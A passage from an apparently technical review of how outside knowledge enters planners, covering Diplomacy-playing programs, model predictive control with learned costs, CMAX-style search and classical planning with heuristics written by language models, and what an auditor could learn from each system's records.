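In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria have the same value, and a player who follows any of them gets at least that value on average, whatever the opponent does. In Diplomacy, which has seven players, a position has no single value until someone specifies how the others will play, and even unlimited computing time would not supply that information.

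### A search one turn deep

A unit has 26 legal orders on average and a player may have up to 17 units, so a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible *actions*, or complete sets of orders. No program can expand them all. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) therefore used one learned function to propose likely actions for each player and another to estimate every player's final score from a position. Later programs put the two functions in separate networks.

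The program SearchBot starts each turn by listing the most probable actions for each of the seven players, usually five for every unit the player has. It then tries combinations of these actions. The rules determine the position that results from each combination, the proposal function plays on for two or three more turns, and the value function scores the position reached.

SearchBot chooses among the candidates with an algorithm called regret matching. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the player's current mix of actions. In the next round, it picks actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring negative ones, so totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. SearchBot runs between 256 and 4,096 rounds of this for all players, then draws its own action from the final mix.

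Both functions were trained on 46,148 human games from webdiplomacy.net, and the proposals imitate only players with above-average ratings. Human play thus influences which actions the search considers, how it predicts the next few turns and how it scores the outcome. In 116 anonymous games against people on the same website, SearchBot averaged a score of 26.6% and ranked 17th of 901 players. Search added a lot to the proposal function, which alone scored 20.2% against six copies of DipNet, an older program that imitates people, while SearchBot scored 51.1%.

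Gray and colleagues also checked whether players who each ran their own search would settle on clashing equilibria. The average of the results from independent searches was about as close to an equilibrium as the individual results were. But the searches may have agreed because they all used the same candidates and learned functions, so programs with different networks might not agree.

### DORA learns without human games

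Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, removed the human games. Their program, DORA, starts with random networks and learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero does. At each position *s* it runs a one-turn search and moves its value estimate towards the result:

V(s) ← (1 − α) · V(s) + α · Σₐ σ(a) · V(sₐ)

Here *a* is a combination of actions by all the players, σ(a) is its probability in the equilibrium that the search found, and sₐ is the position it leads to. The constant α sets the size of the step, and the scores at the end of a game come from the rules. The proposal network learns to predict σ. If early searches happen to settle on one convention, both networks learn it, and later searches start from that convention.

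A program trained without human games may also fail to find good actions at all. In one game between a person and an early version of DORA, a French army was deep in Austrian territory. Austria had more than four million legal actions, and only two of them would dislodge the army and block its escape to the east. Human players soon spotted them, but neither was among the program's candidates. DORA therefore looks for new candidates by taking a good action, picking a random place on the map and giving new orders to the player's units around it. It generates up to 1,000 such variants and adds the best one to the candidates if the improvement is large enough.

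This worked well in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, which has the same map and the same orders. Five leading players of this version, including the top-ranked one, played 26 games against DORA. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Adjusting for luck in DORA's random choices lowers its overall average from 87% to 78%. An agent can therefore learn to play well without human games even when the number of possible actions is huge.

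In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of a program among six copies of another. They also trained a program that started from human games and then played against itself. Each row of the table gives the single copy's score. Parity is one seventh, or 14.3%.

| Single copy | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
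| DORA | 11.0% | 7.5% and 3.2% (two separate training runs) | 2.2% |
| Human-started program | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

If DORA scored 11.0% simply because it is weaker than SearchBot, then SearchBot should do well among six DORAs, but it scored only 1.1%. The two DORA runs are better evidence that conventions matter. They used the same method with different random seeds, so they should have been about equally skilled. Yet each scored well below parity among copies of the other, probably because each run had settled on its own conventions.

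A Go network trained by self-play learns only what the rules imply. A DORA run also learns its own copies' habits, which depend partly on the random seed. In a game among those copies, these habits are outside knowledge, even though DORA used no outside data.

The gap between 11.0% and 36.3% does not isolate the effect of human games, because the two programs differed in other ways. The human-started program kept its human-trained proposal network fixed during its training games and did not use DORA's action discovery. Bakhtin and colleagues also stopped its training after 50,000 updates, compared with 600,000 for DORA. The newer network design explains little of the human-started program's success, since a SearchBot retrained with that design scored only 13.9% against six of the original SearchBots.

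An appendix reports a fairer comparison between two programs that updated their proposal networks, trained for 300,000 updates and did not use action discovery. Against six SearchBots, the program that started from human games scored 18.6% and the one that started from scratch scored 3.5%. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conventions, because a program can also learn good tactics from human games, and those tactics follow from the rules but a program may fail to find them. Another 60,000 updates with action discovery raised the score of the program that started from scratch to 8.0%.

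Conventions explain the effect of further training better than tactics do. With its proposals fixed, the human-started program fell from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 28.4% after 300,000. More self-play would not normally make a program worse at tactics, but it gives the program time to drift away from human habits. Keeping the human proposals fixed slowed that drift. After 300,000 updates, the program was at 28.4% with the proposals fixed, compared with 18.6% when they were not.

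### Keeping the search close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, built the human habits into the search. Their method, piKL, penalises each player in the search for departing from τ, a policy that imitates people. A player chooses action probabilities π to maximise

Σₐ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σₐ π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a))

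Q(a) is the expected value of action *a* against the other players' current strategies. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if π matches τ and grows as they move apart. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so Q(a) − λ · log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

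π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Suppose two actions have values of 0.50 and 0.45, and people choose the first 10% of the time and the second 90%. At λ = 0.1 the weights are 0.1 × e⁵ = 14.8 and 0.9 × e⁴·⁵ = 81.0, so the second action gets a probability of 81.0/95.8, or about 85%.

| λ | First action (value 0.50) | Second action (value 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 85% |
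| 0.023 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% | About 2 in 10²¹ |

The human policy works like a bonus of λ · log τ(a) added to each action's value. At λ = 0.1, the second action's bonus is 0.22 higher than the first's, so the second action comes out ahead even though its value is 0.05 lower. An auditor who has τ and λ can subtract this bonus, as she could with Deep Blue's bonuses for grandmaster moves.

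AlphaZero's search also favours moves with high prior probability, but the prior's influence fades as visits accumulate. In piKL, λ stays fixed however long the search runs, so more computation does not remove the influence of human play. The penalty applies to all seven players, so the search models the other six as playing roughly as people do.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method with networks trained on human games. They measured how well each program predicted the orders in 226 human games left out of training, and how it scored against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as high. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. In a mixed pool of eight programs, its average score was 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for search without the penalty.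 Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so this lead could be due to chance.

DORA predicted 29.1% of human orders, and the program that started from human data predicted 37.8%. The self-play network for Go predicted about half of professional moves. The two games differ too much for an exact comparison, but one would expect a low figure for DORA in a game where less of how people play follows from the rules.

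### The tournament against people

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used the penalty during training as well as in play. Their program, Diplodocus, starts from networks trained on about 46,000 games from webdiplomacy.net, then plays against itself with the human policy still fixed as τ.

During each search, Diplodocus gives every player a λ drawn at random from several values. The higher a player's λ, the more closely it sticks to human habits instead of going for the highest score. After the first turn, Diplodocus picks its own action with λ = 0.0001, so it models the other players as following human habits but hardly follows them itself.

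In the tournament, 62 people played 200 games, with six people and one program in each. They knew that one player was a program, but not which one. The organisers paid them by the hour rather than by results, to discourage collusion. Four programs played 50 games each: two versions of Diplodocus, a retrained DORA, and BRBot, which had learned the best reply to a policy that imitates people.

| Program | Role of human games in training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
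|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Starting point and constant reference | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Starting point and constant reference | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Starting point and model of opponents | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks are based on Elo ratings and include everyone who played at least five games. The margins are standard errors. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that these margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players or clearly better than BRBot. The difference between DORA and either version of Diplodocus is more convincing because it exceeds two and a half standard errors.

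Three expert players reviewed games by all four programs without knowing which was which. Two praised Diplodocus-Low and the third called it very weak, but all three thought DORA was poor. One wrote that it seemed to "misjudge what humans are likely to do". In a game as Turkey, DORA repeatedly seemed to count on Russia not attacking. Another expert noted that it attacked too many players at once and did not account for the risk that they would turn against it.

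DORA and Diplodocus also differ in their search methods, so the tournament does not isolate the effect of human data. A separate test gives a closer comparison because its programs shared the same network design. In a population of mostly human-like programs, DORA scored 13%. A program that started from human games and then trained freely through self-play scored 15%, so self-play had apparently erased most of the benefit of starting from human games. A version that kept the human proposals fixed during training scored 20%, and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

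Applying the penalty only during play made little difference to a program whose networks had learned purely by imitation. The penalty helped much more when the networks had also trained with it. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the networks learned in training, which an auditor cannot remove by subtracting a bonus.

### A language model that learns from the search

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to play Diplomacy, starting from Llama 3 8B, which Meta had trained on general text. The model receives a written description of the board and chooses an order for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already chosen.

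To produce training data, Xu and colleagues had DipNet play games and used piKL search to evaluate the actions, with DipNet as the human-like policy τ. They then trained the language model, DipLLM, to favour actions that had high values in the search. In a population of five programs, all playing without search, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero, Meta's 2022 program for the full game with negotiation, scored 20.8%. The paper reports that DipLLM used 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, but this figure depends on an estimate of Cicero's data based on the number of graphics processors Cicero used.

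DipLLM's fine-tuning data consist of games played by a program and values computed by a search. These data need not include any human games to carry human influence, because DipNet learned from human games and passed their influence on, as happened with AlphaGo's value network. Llama's general training text may be another source of human knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 9.9% against six DipNets when choosing orders one at a time, compared with 29.4% after fine-tuning. It is impossible to tell from these scores whether the 9.9% came from general reasoning or from articles about Diplomacy in the training text.

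DipLLM can also play without comparing successor positions, and it then leaves no search record. An auditor could confirm that its orders were legal but could confirm little else.

### What an auditor could learn from each record

Suppose the auditor has complete search records from DORA and Diplodocus for the Munich position. DORA, playing France, attacks, while Diplodocus supports an Italian attack. She could replay both records without finding a fault. But if Diplodocus rated the support highly because players on one website usually attack from Tyrol, she would not learn that from the records.

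If the record includes τ and λ, she can rerun the search with a τ that gives every candidate the same probability. Any order that changes depended on the human policy at that step. Orders that stay the same may still depend on human games, because those games also shaped the candidate list and the values.

She would have learned much more about Diplodocus from the training-data record, which includes the website and the fact that the imitation policy learned only from the better half of its players. From this she could expect the program to do well with similar people and possibly badly with others. The human-started program of 2021 had this weakness. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but 3.2% against six DORAs. DORA's record would show no human games, which would warn her that it might misjudge human opponents. A planner with no model of people, which Kumar and Garrabrant recommend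 for some tasks, would have the same handicap in Diplomacy.

A record of a program's training data does not show how much human knowledge survived training. Diplodocus and the freely trained program that scored 15% both started from human games, and they differ visibly only in their results and their predictions of human orders. The record also cannot distinguish two DORA runs with incompatible conventions, because both trained only on self-play. A researcher would have to make the two programs play each other to find the difference.

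The designers could also include the human policy in the supplied model, as an explicit description of how the other six players behave. The policy would then no longer be outside knowledge, and people could test and dispute its predictions before the program played. It would still be hard to read, because it would be a neural network.

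## Controllers with a wrong model and a value function learned on the real system

A program that plays Go or Diplomacy searches using the actual rules of the game, but a controller for a robot or a chemical plant rarely has such an accurate model. Engineers simplify the physics to keep the computation fast, and they may not know the weight of a load or the friction of a floor. A value function trained on the real system can make up for some of these errors, even if nobody corrects the model.

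*Model predictive control* is a common way to run such machines. The controller plans a few steps ahead in the model, carries out the first action, measures the result and plans again. In the form that Gros and Zanon (2019) use in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, it starts from the measured state x₀ and looks for the actions u₀ to uₙ₋₁ that minimise

Σₖ γᵏ · L(xₖ, uₖ) + γⁿ · T(xₙ)

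The sum runs over steps k = 0 to n − 1, where n is the planning horizon. The model predicts each state from the previous state and action. L is the cost of a step, and T estimates the remaining cost after the last predicted state. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a lower γ gives later costs less weight.

Replanning limits the damage from a bad prediction, but the next plan uses the same model and may repeat the mistake. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) gives the example of a robot that pushes objects across a table. In the robot's model, an object stops when the pushing stops. If the object rolls, the robot keeps over-correcting until it pushes the object off the table.

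### A forklift with two places to put a crate

Suppose a forklift has to put a crate away. Action A leaves it on a ramp by the door and costs 1. Action B takes it to a shelf and costs 2. The supplied model predicts that the crate will stay where the forklift puts it, with no further cost, so the controller picks A. In reality, crates slide off the ramp, and fetching one back costs 10. A value function trained on the forklift's real costs accounts for this.

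| Action | Cost of the action | Remaining cost, from the model | Total | Remaining cost, learned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ramp | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| B: shelf | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With the learned values, the controller picks B. In both runs it expands the start state once and generates the same two legal successors. The search records differ only in the scores. Under the supplied model, the second plan costs 1 more than the best plan.

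The learned value is correct for the real system, but it isn't admissible in the supplied model, where the remaining cost is 0. Requiring an admissible heuristic would keep this outside knowledge out of the plan, and the controller would go back to leaving crates on the ramp.

A learned value at the end of the plan doesn't correct every kind of error. Suppose crates stay put once they are on the ramp, but the forklift always drops them on the way up, and clearing up costs 10. The model still predicts a crate on the ramp. The value function correctly gives 0 for that state, so A has a total of 1 and the controller picks it. The value function may also have learned that a dropped crate costs 10, but the model never predicts one, so the controller never looks up that value.

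### Correcting the cost of each step

Gros and Zanon showed that a controller can get round such errors if someone changes the costs it plans with. Let V*(s) be the lowest expected cost from state *s* on the real system, and let s′ be the real next state after action *a*. Then

Q*(s, a) = L(s, a) + γ · E[V*(s′)]

is the expected cost of taking action *a* and acting optimally afterwards, where E stands for the average over the possible next states. V*(s) is the lowest value of Q*(s, a) over all actions. Now let ŝ′ be the next state that the model predicts. The modified cost is

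L̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ · E[V*(ŝ′)]

or infinity where the last average isn't finite. Putting in the definition of Q* gives a form that is easier to read:

L̂(s, a) = L(s, a) + γ · (E[V*(s′)] − E[V*(ŝ′)])

The controller's cost L̂ is the original cost L plus the real value of the state the action leads to, minus the real value of the state the model predicts. For the forklift that drops crates, with γ = 1, action A now has a cost of 1 + 10 − 0 = 11. Action B still has a cost of 2, because the model is right about the shelf. With a perfect model, the difference is zero everywhere and L̂ equals L.

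They prove in Theorem 1 that a controller that plans in the wrong model still chooses the real system's optimal action if it uses L̂ as the step cost and V* as the final cost T. The values it computes also equal V* and Q*. Both results hold for any horizon, even if the real system is random and the model is deterministic.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the control problem on the real system must have well-defined values, finite for at least some states. Second, if the real system's optimal policy is run in the model, the expected V* of the predicted states must stay finite at every step. The second condition fails if the model wrongly predicts that this policy will break a hard limit, because states beyond the limit have infinite cost.

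The proof rearranges a sum. Leaving out the averages, the total cost of a plan is

γⁿ · V*(xₙ) + Σₖ γᵏ · [Q*(xₖ, uₖ) − γ · V*(xₖ₊₁)]

The last term subtracts exactly the final cost γⁿ · V*(xₙ), so the two cancel. Moving each of the other subtracted values to the step that starts from that state gives

Q*(x₀, u₀) + Σₖ γᵏ · [Q*(xₖ, uₖ) − V*(xₖ)]

where the sum now runs from k = 1 to n − 1. No bracket can be negative, because V* is the lowest value of Q*, and a bracket is zero if the action is optimal on the real system. The same policy also minimises the first term. It therefore gives the lowest total regardless of which states the model predicts.

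The model thus does not affect which action is chosen. All the knowledge is in Q*, and anyone who had Q* could pick the lowest-value action without planning. The controller would still produce a full record of predicted states and costs, all following from the supplied model.

### When the final cost is missing

Gros and Zanon work through an example with a single number as the state. If we ignore noise and set γ = 1, the real system follows x′ = x + u and each step costs x² + 2u². The best action is u = −0.5x, and the total cost from then on is 2x². The wrong model is x′ = 2x + u, and the modified cost is −5x² − 4xu + 2u².

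If the controller always applies u = −Kx, the real total is (1 + 2K²) / (1 − (1 − K)²) times x². This gives the last column of the table.

| Model | Step cost | Final cost V* | Action | Real total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Original | Not needed | −0.5x | 2x² |
| Wrong | Original | None, unlimited horizon | −1.57x | 8.8x² |
| Wrong | Modified | Yes, any horizon | −0.5x | 2x² |
| Wrong | Modified | None, unlimited horizon | −1.33x | 5.1x² |

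The last row shows that the modified step cost alone isn't enough here. Under the best real policy, the wrong model predicts that the state will grow by half at every step, so the discounted value of the last predicted state never goes to zero. Gros and Zanon allow a controller with an unlimited horizon to drop the final cost only if it does. Without the final cost, a standard solution method finds a policy that brings the model's state to rest, which is wrong for the real system.

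### Learning the costs from data

Calculating L̂ exactly requires the real system's dynamics, which would already be in the model if they were known. Gros and Zanon therefore give the controller adjustable costs and limits and tune them by reinforcement learning. After each real step, the program compares the total future cost it had predicted with the cost it observed plus its estimate of the future cost from the new state, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. Gros and Zanon acknowledge that in most practical cases no setting of the parameters reproduces L̂ exactly, so the controller is only approximately optimal.

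They tried this in two simulations. In the first, random disturbances kept pushing a state below its lower limit, which carried a large penalty. After tuning, the controller avoided most of these violations. In the second, an evaporator had to keep its product's concentration above a minimum, and the tuned controller left a larger safety margin and reduced costs by about 7%. When the simulated evaporator matched the model exactly, tuning changed almost nothing, which is consistent with the theorem.

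In both of these main results, the tuning could also change the model. It could add a constant to the model's predictions, and in the first simulation it could change all of the model's parameters, which didn't converge to their true values. Gros and Zanon also ran the first simulation with the model fixed. Performance still improved, mostly because the program tightened the limits, but it didn't reach the same level. According to the theorem, adjusting the costs alone can be enough, but this run suggests that a simple set of adjustable costs and limits may not be.

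Later work has mostly looked for better ways to do the tuning. *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (2025) trains a controller of this type with Q-learning, a standard method that fits an estimate of Q* to observed costs. Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion*, avoid repeatedly solving the planning problem during training. They record the actions and resulting costs of a commercial humanoid robot walking in a detailed simulation, run the same actions through the simplified model, and adjust the parameters until the two total costs agree. The simulated robot walked better and coped better with disturbances than it did with hand-tuned costs.

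In *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control*, Nejatbakhsh Esfahani and Mohammadpour Velni (2025) want to tune the costs with fewer trials on the real machine. Their version of the theorem leaves the cost of the first step unchanged, so its proof works only if the model's prediction for that step has the right value. The forklift that drops crates would not meet this condition. A would keep its cost of 1, and the controller would pick it.

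Another option is to keep the original costs and change the model. In *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) ask which wrong models still lead to optimal decisions. One sufficient condition is that E[V*(s′)] − E[V*(ŝ′)], the difference in the formula for L̂, is the same for every state and action. It then adds the same amount to every option and can't change the choice.

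They also show that the model that best fits the data may not be the best for making decisions. In their example, a battery holds between 0 and 1 units of energy, and its owner buys energy at twice the price she sells it for. Random local use and production shift the charge by up to 0.05 per step. A model that correctly predicts the average charge still gives a policy that differs significantly from the best one. Because the model leaves out these random shifts, selling down to exactly zero looks safe, but the real charge would end up below zero about half the time.

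Anand and colleagues suggest tuning the model itself for good decisions. The tuned model may then make worse predictions by design, and an engineer who read it as a description of the battery would be misled. *Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (2026) is more compatible with an audit because it combines tuning with continual re-estimation of the real dynamics, and it shows that this combination converges to an optimal controller. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) examines how stable and how close to optimal uncorrected controllers remain when their model is wrong.

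### Blending the model with a learned value

Many controllers use a learned value function only as the final cost T. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that this lets the controller look further ahead but does not correct errors within the horizon, as with the dropped crate. With a horizon of 64 steps, the prediction can drift for 64 steps before the value function scores the final predicted state, which the machine may never reach.

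They prove a bound on how much worse than optimal such a controller can be. Suppose that, for any state and action, the model's transition probabilities differ from the real ones by at most α in total and its step cost is wrong by at most α. Suppose also that the learned value is wrong by at most ε. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the bound simplifies to

αγn / ((1 − γ)(1 − γⁿ)) + 2α / (1 − γ) + 2γⁿε / (1 − γⁿ)

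The first two terms come from the model and the third from the learned value. Here are the results for γ = 0.99, α = 0.001 and ε = 0.1:

| Horizon | Part due to the model | Part due to the learned value | Bound on the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10.1 | 19.8 | 29.9 |
| 20 steps | 11.1 | 0.9 | 12.0 |
| 64 steps | 13.6 | 0.2 | 13.8 |

A longer horizon makes the controller depend more on the model and less on the learned value, so an intermediate horizon works best. The bound is loose. In this example the total cost can't exceed 100, so a model error of just 0.01 would make the bound useless. Engineers also seldom know α or ε, so they usually can't use the bound to choose the horizon.

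Bhardwaj and colleagues instead consult the learned value at every step. Their program, MPQ(λ), learns an estimate Q̂ of the cost of each action and blends it with the model's prediction:

Q^λ(xₖ, uₖ) = (1 − λ) · Q̂(xₖ, uₖ) + λ · [L(xₖ, uₖ) + γ · Q^λ(xₖ₊₁, uₖ₊₁)]

At the horizon, the program uses Q̂ alone. With λ = 1, the program is ordinary model predictive control with a learned final cost, and with λ = 0 it does not use the model.

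In the example of the forklift that drops crates, with a horizon of one step and γ = 1, the program has learned from experience that action A has a cost of 11, while the model predicts 1. The blended cost is (1 − λ) · 11 + λ · 1 = 11 − 10λ. Action B has a cost of 2 by either method, so the program picks B if λ is below 0.9. It can learn the 11 only after trying A or something similar. Q̂ is mostly noise early in training, so λ starts at 1 and falls as data come in.

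They tested the program on three simulated tasks. An unaltered simulation stood in for the real system, and the controller's model was deliberately wrong.

| Task | Error in the controller's model | Effect on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole hinged to a moving cart | Cart and pole too light | Pushes too weakly |
| Put a peg in a hole with a seven-joint arm | Ignores sensor noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm | Gets near the hole but often misses |
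| Turn a pen in a 24-joint robot hand | Too much mass, inertia and friction | Uses too much force and drops the pen |

In the cart task, the model's masses were set to half their true values. For a wide range of λ, the program beat a controller that used this wrong model without a value function. It did badly at λ = 0.95 and λ = 1, and its performance also began to drop when λ fell below 0.6. The poor result at λ = 1 is the best evidence that using the learned value only at the horizon isn't enough, because nothing but the weighting changed.

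The program also beat a controller with the correct masses. That controller had no value function and planned only up to its horizon, so the comparison doesn't show that learned values are better than a correct model. On the pen task, the blend raised the success rate by at least 30% over plain control with the same wrong model. A standard model-free method made no progress on that task in 150,000 steps.

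MPQ(λ) broke down when the model was extremely wrong. With the pen's mass, inertia and friction set to double their true values, it no longer matched a controller with the correct model. In the cart task, large model errors stopped it from improving or made the learning diverge, and learning without a model worked better. The way MPQ(λ) trains Q̂ helps explain this. It adds the observed cost of one real step to a blended estimate of the remaining cost, which comes partly from the wrong model. Some of the model's errors therefore get into Q̂, much as human influence got into AlphaGo's value network through its self-play games.

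### Search that remembers where the model failed

Robots that plan with a search like A* can use the same idea by keeping a human-readable list of the states and actions where the model was wrong. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) introduced a program called CMAX, which expands a limited number of states, carries out the first action of the best plan and compares the result with the model's prediction. If they differ, CMAX leaves the model unchanged but raises the cost of that action in that state to the number of states in the problem. Each ordinary step costs at most 1, so this is as much as a path through every state could cost, and the search avoids the action if it can.

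CMAX is guaranteed to reach the goal as long as there is always a path that avoids every action it has penalised. The number of steps is at most the square of the number of states. The guarantee fails if no such path remains. For example, if a robot is standing on a patch of ice that is missing from the model, every action it tries gives an unexpected result, and CMAX soon penalises all of them.

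*CMAX++* (Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev, 2021) scores a wrongly modelled action by adding its observed cost to the current value estimate for the state the robot actually reached. When the search reaches such an action, it adds a dummy state with that score and no successors, because the model can't predict what comes next. CMAX++ reaches the goal in every repetition of a task and eventually finds the lowest-cost real path, provided that the model is optimistic, meaning that it never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal. A model that treats a heavy object as light meets this condition.

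In one simulation, a robot had to drive 200 laps around a track with icy patches that were missing from its model. CMAX did well in the early laps but completed all 200 on only 2 of 10 tracks, because it got stuck on the ice. CMAX++ was slower at first but finished on all 10. In another simulation, a robot arm had to lift a heavy object onto a table 20 times, using a model in which the object was light. The results table gives the average number of steps in successful runs, with the success rate over five different set-ups in brackets.

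| Method | First repetition | 20th repetition |
|---|---|---|
| CMAX | 17.8 (100%) | 15.0 (20%) |
| CMAX++ | 17.0 (100%) | 10.8 (100%) |
| Correct the model from similar past cases | 40.6 (100%) | 12.4 (100%) |
| Correct the model with a neural network | 56.0 (100%) | 37.5 (40%) |
| Q-learning, with values initialised from the model | 172.4 (100%) | 10.2 (80%) |

CMAX++ would be easier to audit than the forklift's value function. Its list of wrongly modelled actions shows where the real machine behaved differently from the planner's model, and each dummy state marks a point where a learned value replaced the model's prediction. These records are less precise in large problems, because the program then treats all similar states as wrongly modelled too and stores its estimates in a neural network.

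*Reducing the Planning Horizon through Reinforcement Learning* (Dunbar, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) describes a program in which learned values eventually replace the planner altogether. The program first follows the planner's actions and learns their actual costs. Once its preferred action in a state stops changing, it adds that state to the planner's goals. The planner then only has to reach one of these states, and the learned policy chooses the actions from there. The policy also explores near the planned routes and may find better ones.

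The test used a 50 × 50 grid with walls and quicksand, where a move went sideways one time in five. The planner's model left out the sideways moves and the cost of quicksand, so the planner looked for the shortest path. Planning with this model alone cost about 950 per run. After 10,000 runs, the combined program had reduced this to about 700 with A* as its planner, and to about 600 with another planner. The combined program had almost stopped searching after 750 runs. The auditor would first see plans that end at states the supplied model doesn't list as goals, and later would have no search record to examine.

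### What an untouched model still rules out

In every version of the forklift example, and in CMAX and CMAX++, the supplied model's dynamics stay as the engineers wrote them, but the plan still depends on facts about the real machine. A rule against editing the model therefore doesn't keep those facts out of the plan. If the auditor has the original costs, she can detect the influence of those facts as she could with Deep Blue's bonuses, by removing the learned numbers and checking whether the action changes. For the forklift that drops crates, she would learn that A's cost had risen by 10, but not why.

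The theorem's proof does not depend on Q* describing the real system. A designer can choose any policy, construct a function Q that is lowest for that policy's actions, and calculate the modified costs from it in the same way. The controller will then follow that policy, even if its model is perfect. If someone can set the costs freely, the model rules out only the actions and predicted states that its hard limits forbid. An auditor who wants the model to constrain the plan therefore has to check the costs as carefully as the dynamics.

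Engineers could instead add what they have learned to the model, where people can dispute it. For example, they could add that the forklift drops crates on the ramp. In the lifting task, the program that corrected its model from similar past cases succeeded every time and ended up less than two steps slower than CMAX++, although it needed more than twice as many steps in the first repetition. Vemula and colleagues chose not to rely on such corrections because many robots use models that take too long to recompute during operation and learning the true dynamics can take a very large number of trials.

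## Classical planning with heuristics written by language models

A learned value function is usually a network or a long table of numbers. A language model can instead write a heuristic as a short computer program, which people can read before the planner uses it. The planner runs the program on each state it generates and does not call the language model again.

Researchers have mostly tried heuristics written by language models in classical planning, where every action has one certain outcome and the planner always knows the current state. The planning language PDDL splits such a problem into two files. The domain file defines the kinds of objects and the actions, and the task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. For example, one domain file for lifts can be used for every building. A heuristic written for a domain must work on tasks its author never saw,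 so it may contain guesses about what those tasks look like.

### Twenty-five programs per domain

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave a language model the domain file, the smallest and the largest training task, example heuristics for two other domains, some of the planner's own code and a checklist. They ran the same prompt 25 times for each domain to get 25 heuristics in Python. They tried each heuristic on the training tasks with greedy best-first search, kept the one that solved the most, and used it on all the test tasks.

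The tests covered eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 90 tasks each. Some tasks need plans of several hundred steps. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, wrote the best programs, which solved 373 of the 720 tasks. The standard FF heuristic solved 243 in the same planner.

FF estimates how many actions are still needed by solving an easier problem in which actions add statements but never delete any. In this easier problem, a lift that moves from floor 3 to floor 2 counts as being on both floors. If Ben is waiting on floor 2 and wants to go to floor 3, FF counts only three actions: move to floor 2, let him board and let him out. The real lift needs four, because it has to go back up. FF works for any PDDL domain, but it can't use knowledge specific to lifts.

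The planner was written in Python, which is much slower than C++. Corrêa and colleagues also ran a baseline planner written in C++, which solved 295 tasks. The closest competitor, a heuristic that another method had learned from solved training tasks, solved 371, so on these tasks a readable program did as well as a learned scoring function.

Any plan the search finds is valid whatever heuristic the language model writes, but with greedy search the heuristic can make the plan longer and change how quickly the search finds it.

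Some of the knowledge in such a program comes from the prompt, and some may come from the model's training text, which probably includes papers and code about these well-known domains. The selection step adds more, because it favors programs whose arbitrary numbers happen to suit the training tasks. The finished program doesn't show which source each line came from.

Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2026), in *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, used a similar method for problems with numbers, such as fuel levels and prices. They gave the language model program code for the actions and the goal instead of PDDL, and it wrote a heuristic in Rust. Search using up to ten heuristics per task from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 247 of 360 competition tasks, compared with 217 for the best single standard heuristic. A combination of six standard heuristics solved 295, although its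 designers had chosen the six by their results on the same tasks.

These programs often add up several penalties, each multiplied by what Tuisov and colleagues call "guessed coefficients". In a version of Pac-Man, for example, a program combines a penalty for danger from ghosts with one for the pellets still to eat. The rules imply the true remaining cost of every state but do not supply a weight for ghosts, so the language model guesses one. With GPT-4.1, showing the model the particular task reduced the number of solved tasks from 247 to 225, although Tuisov and colleagues had expected it to improve the guesses.

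### The corridor in Spanner

In the Spanner domain, a worker walks to a gate and tightens loose nuts there. Spanners lie along the way, and each breaks after tightening one nut. Corrêa and colleagues point out that every map in the competition is a one-way corridor, although the domain file allows any map.

The corridor makes Spanner hard for a heuristic like FF. FF ignores deletions, so in its estimate a used spanner stays usable and one is enough for all the nuts. The heuristic therefore doesn't favor picking up a second. A worker who reaches the gate with too few spanners can't go back for more.

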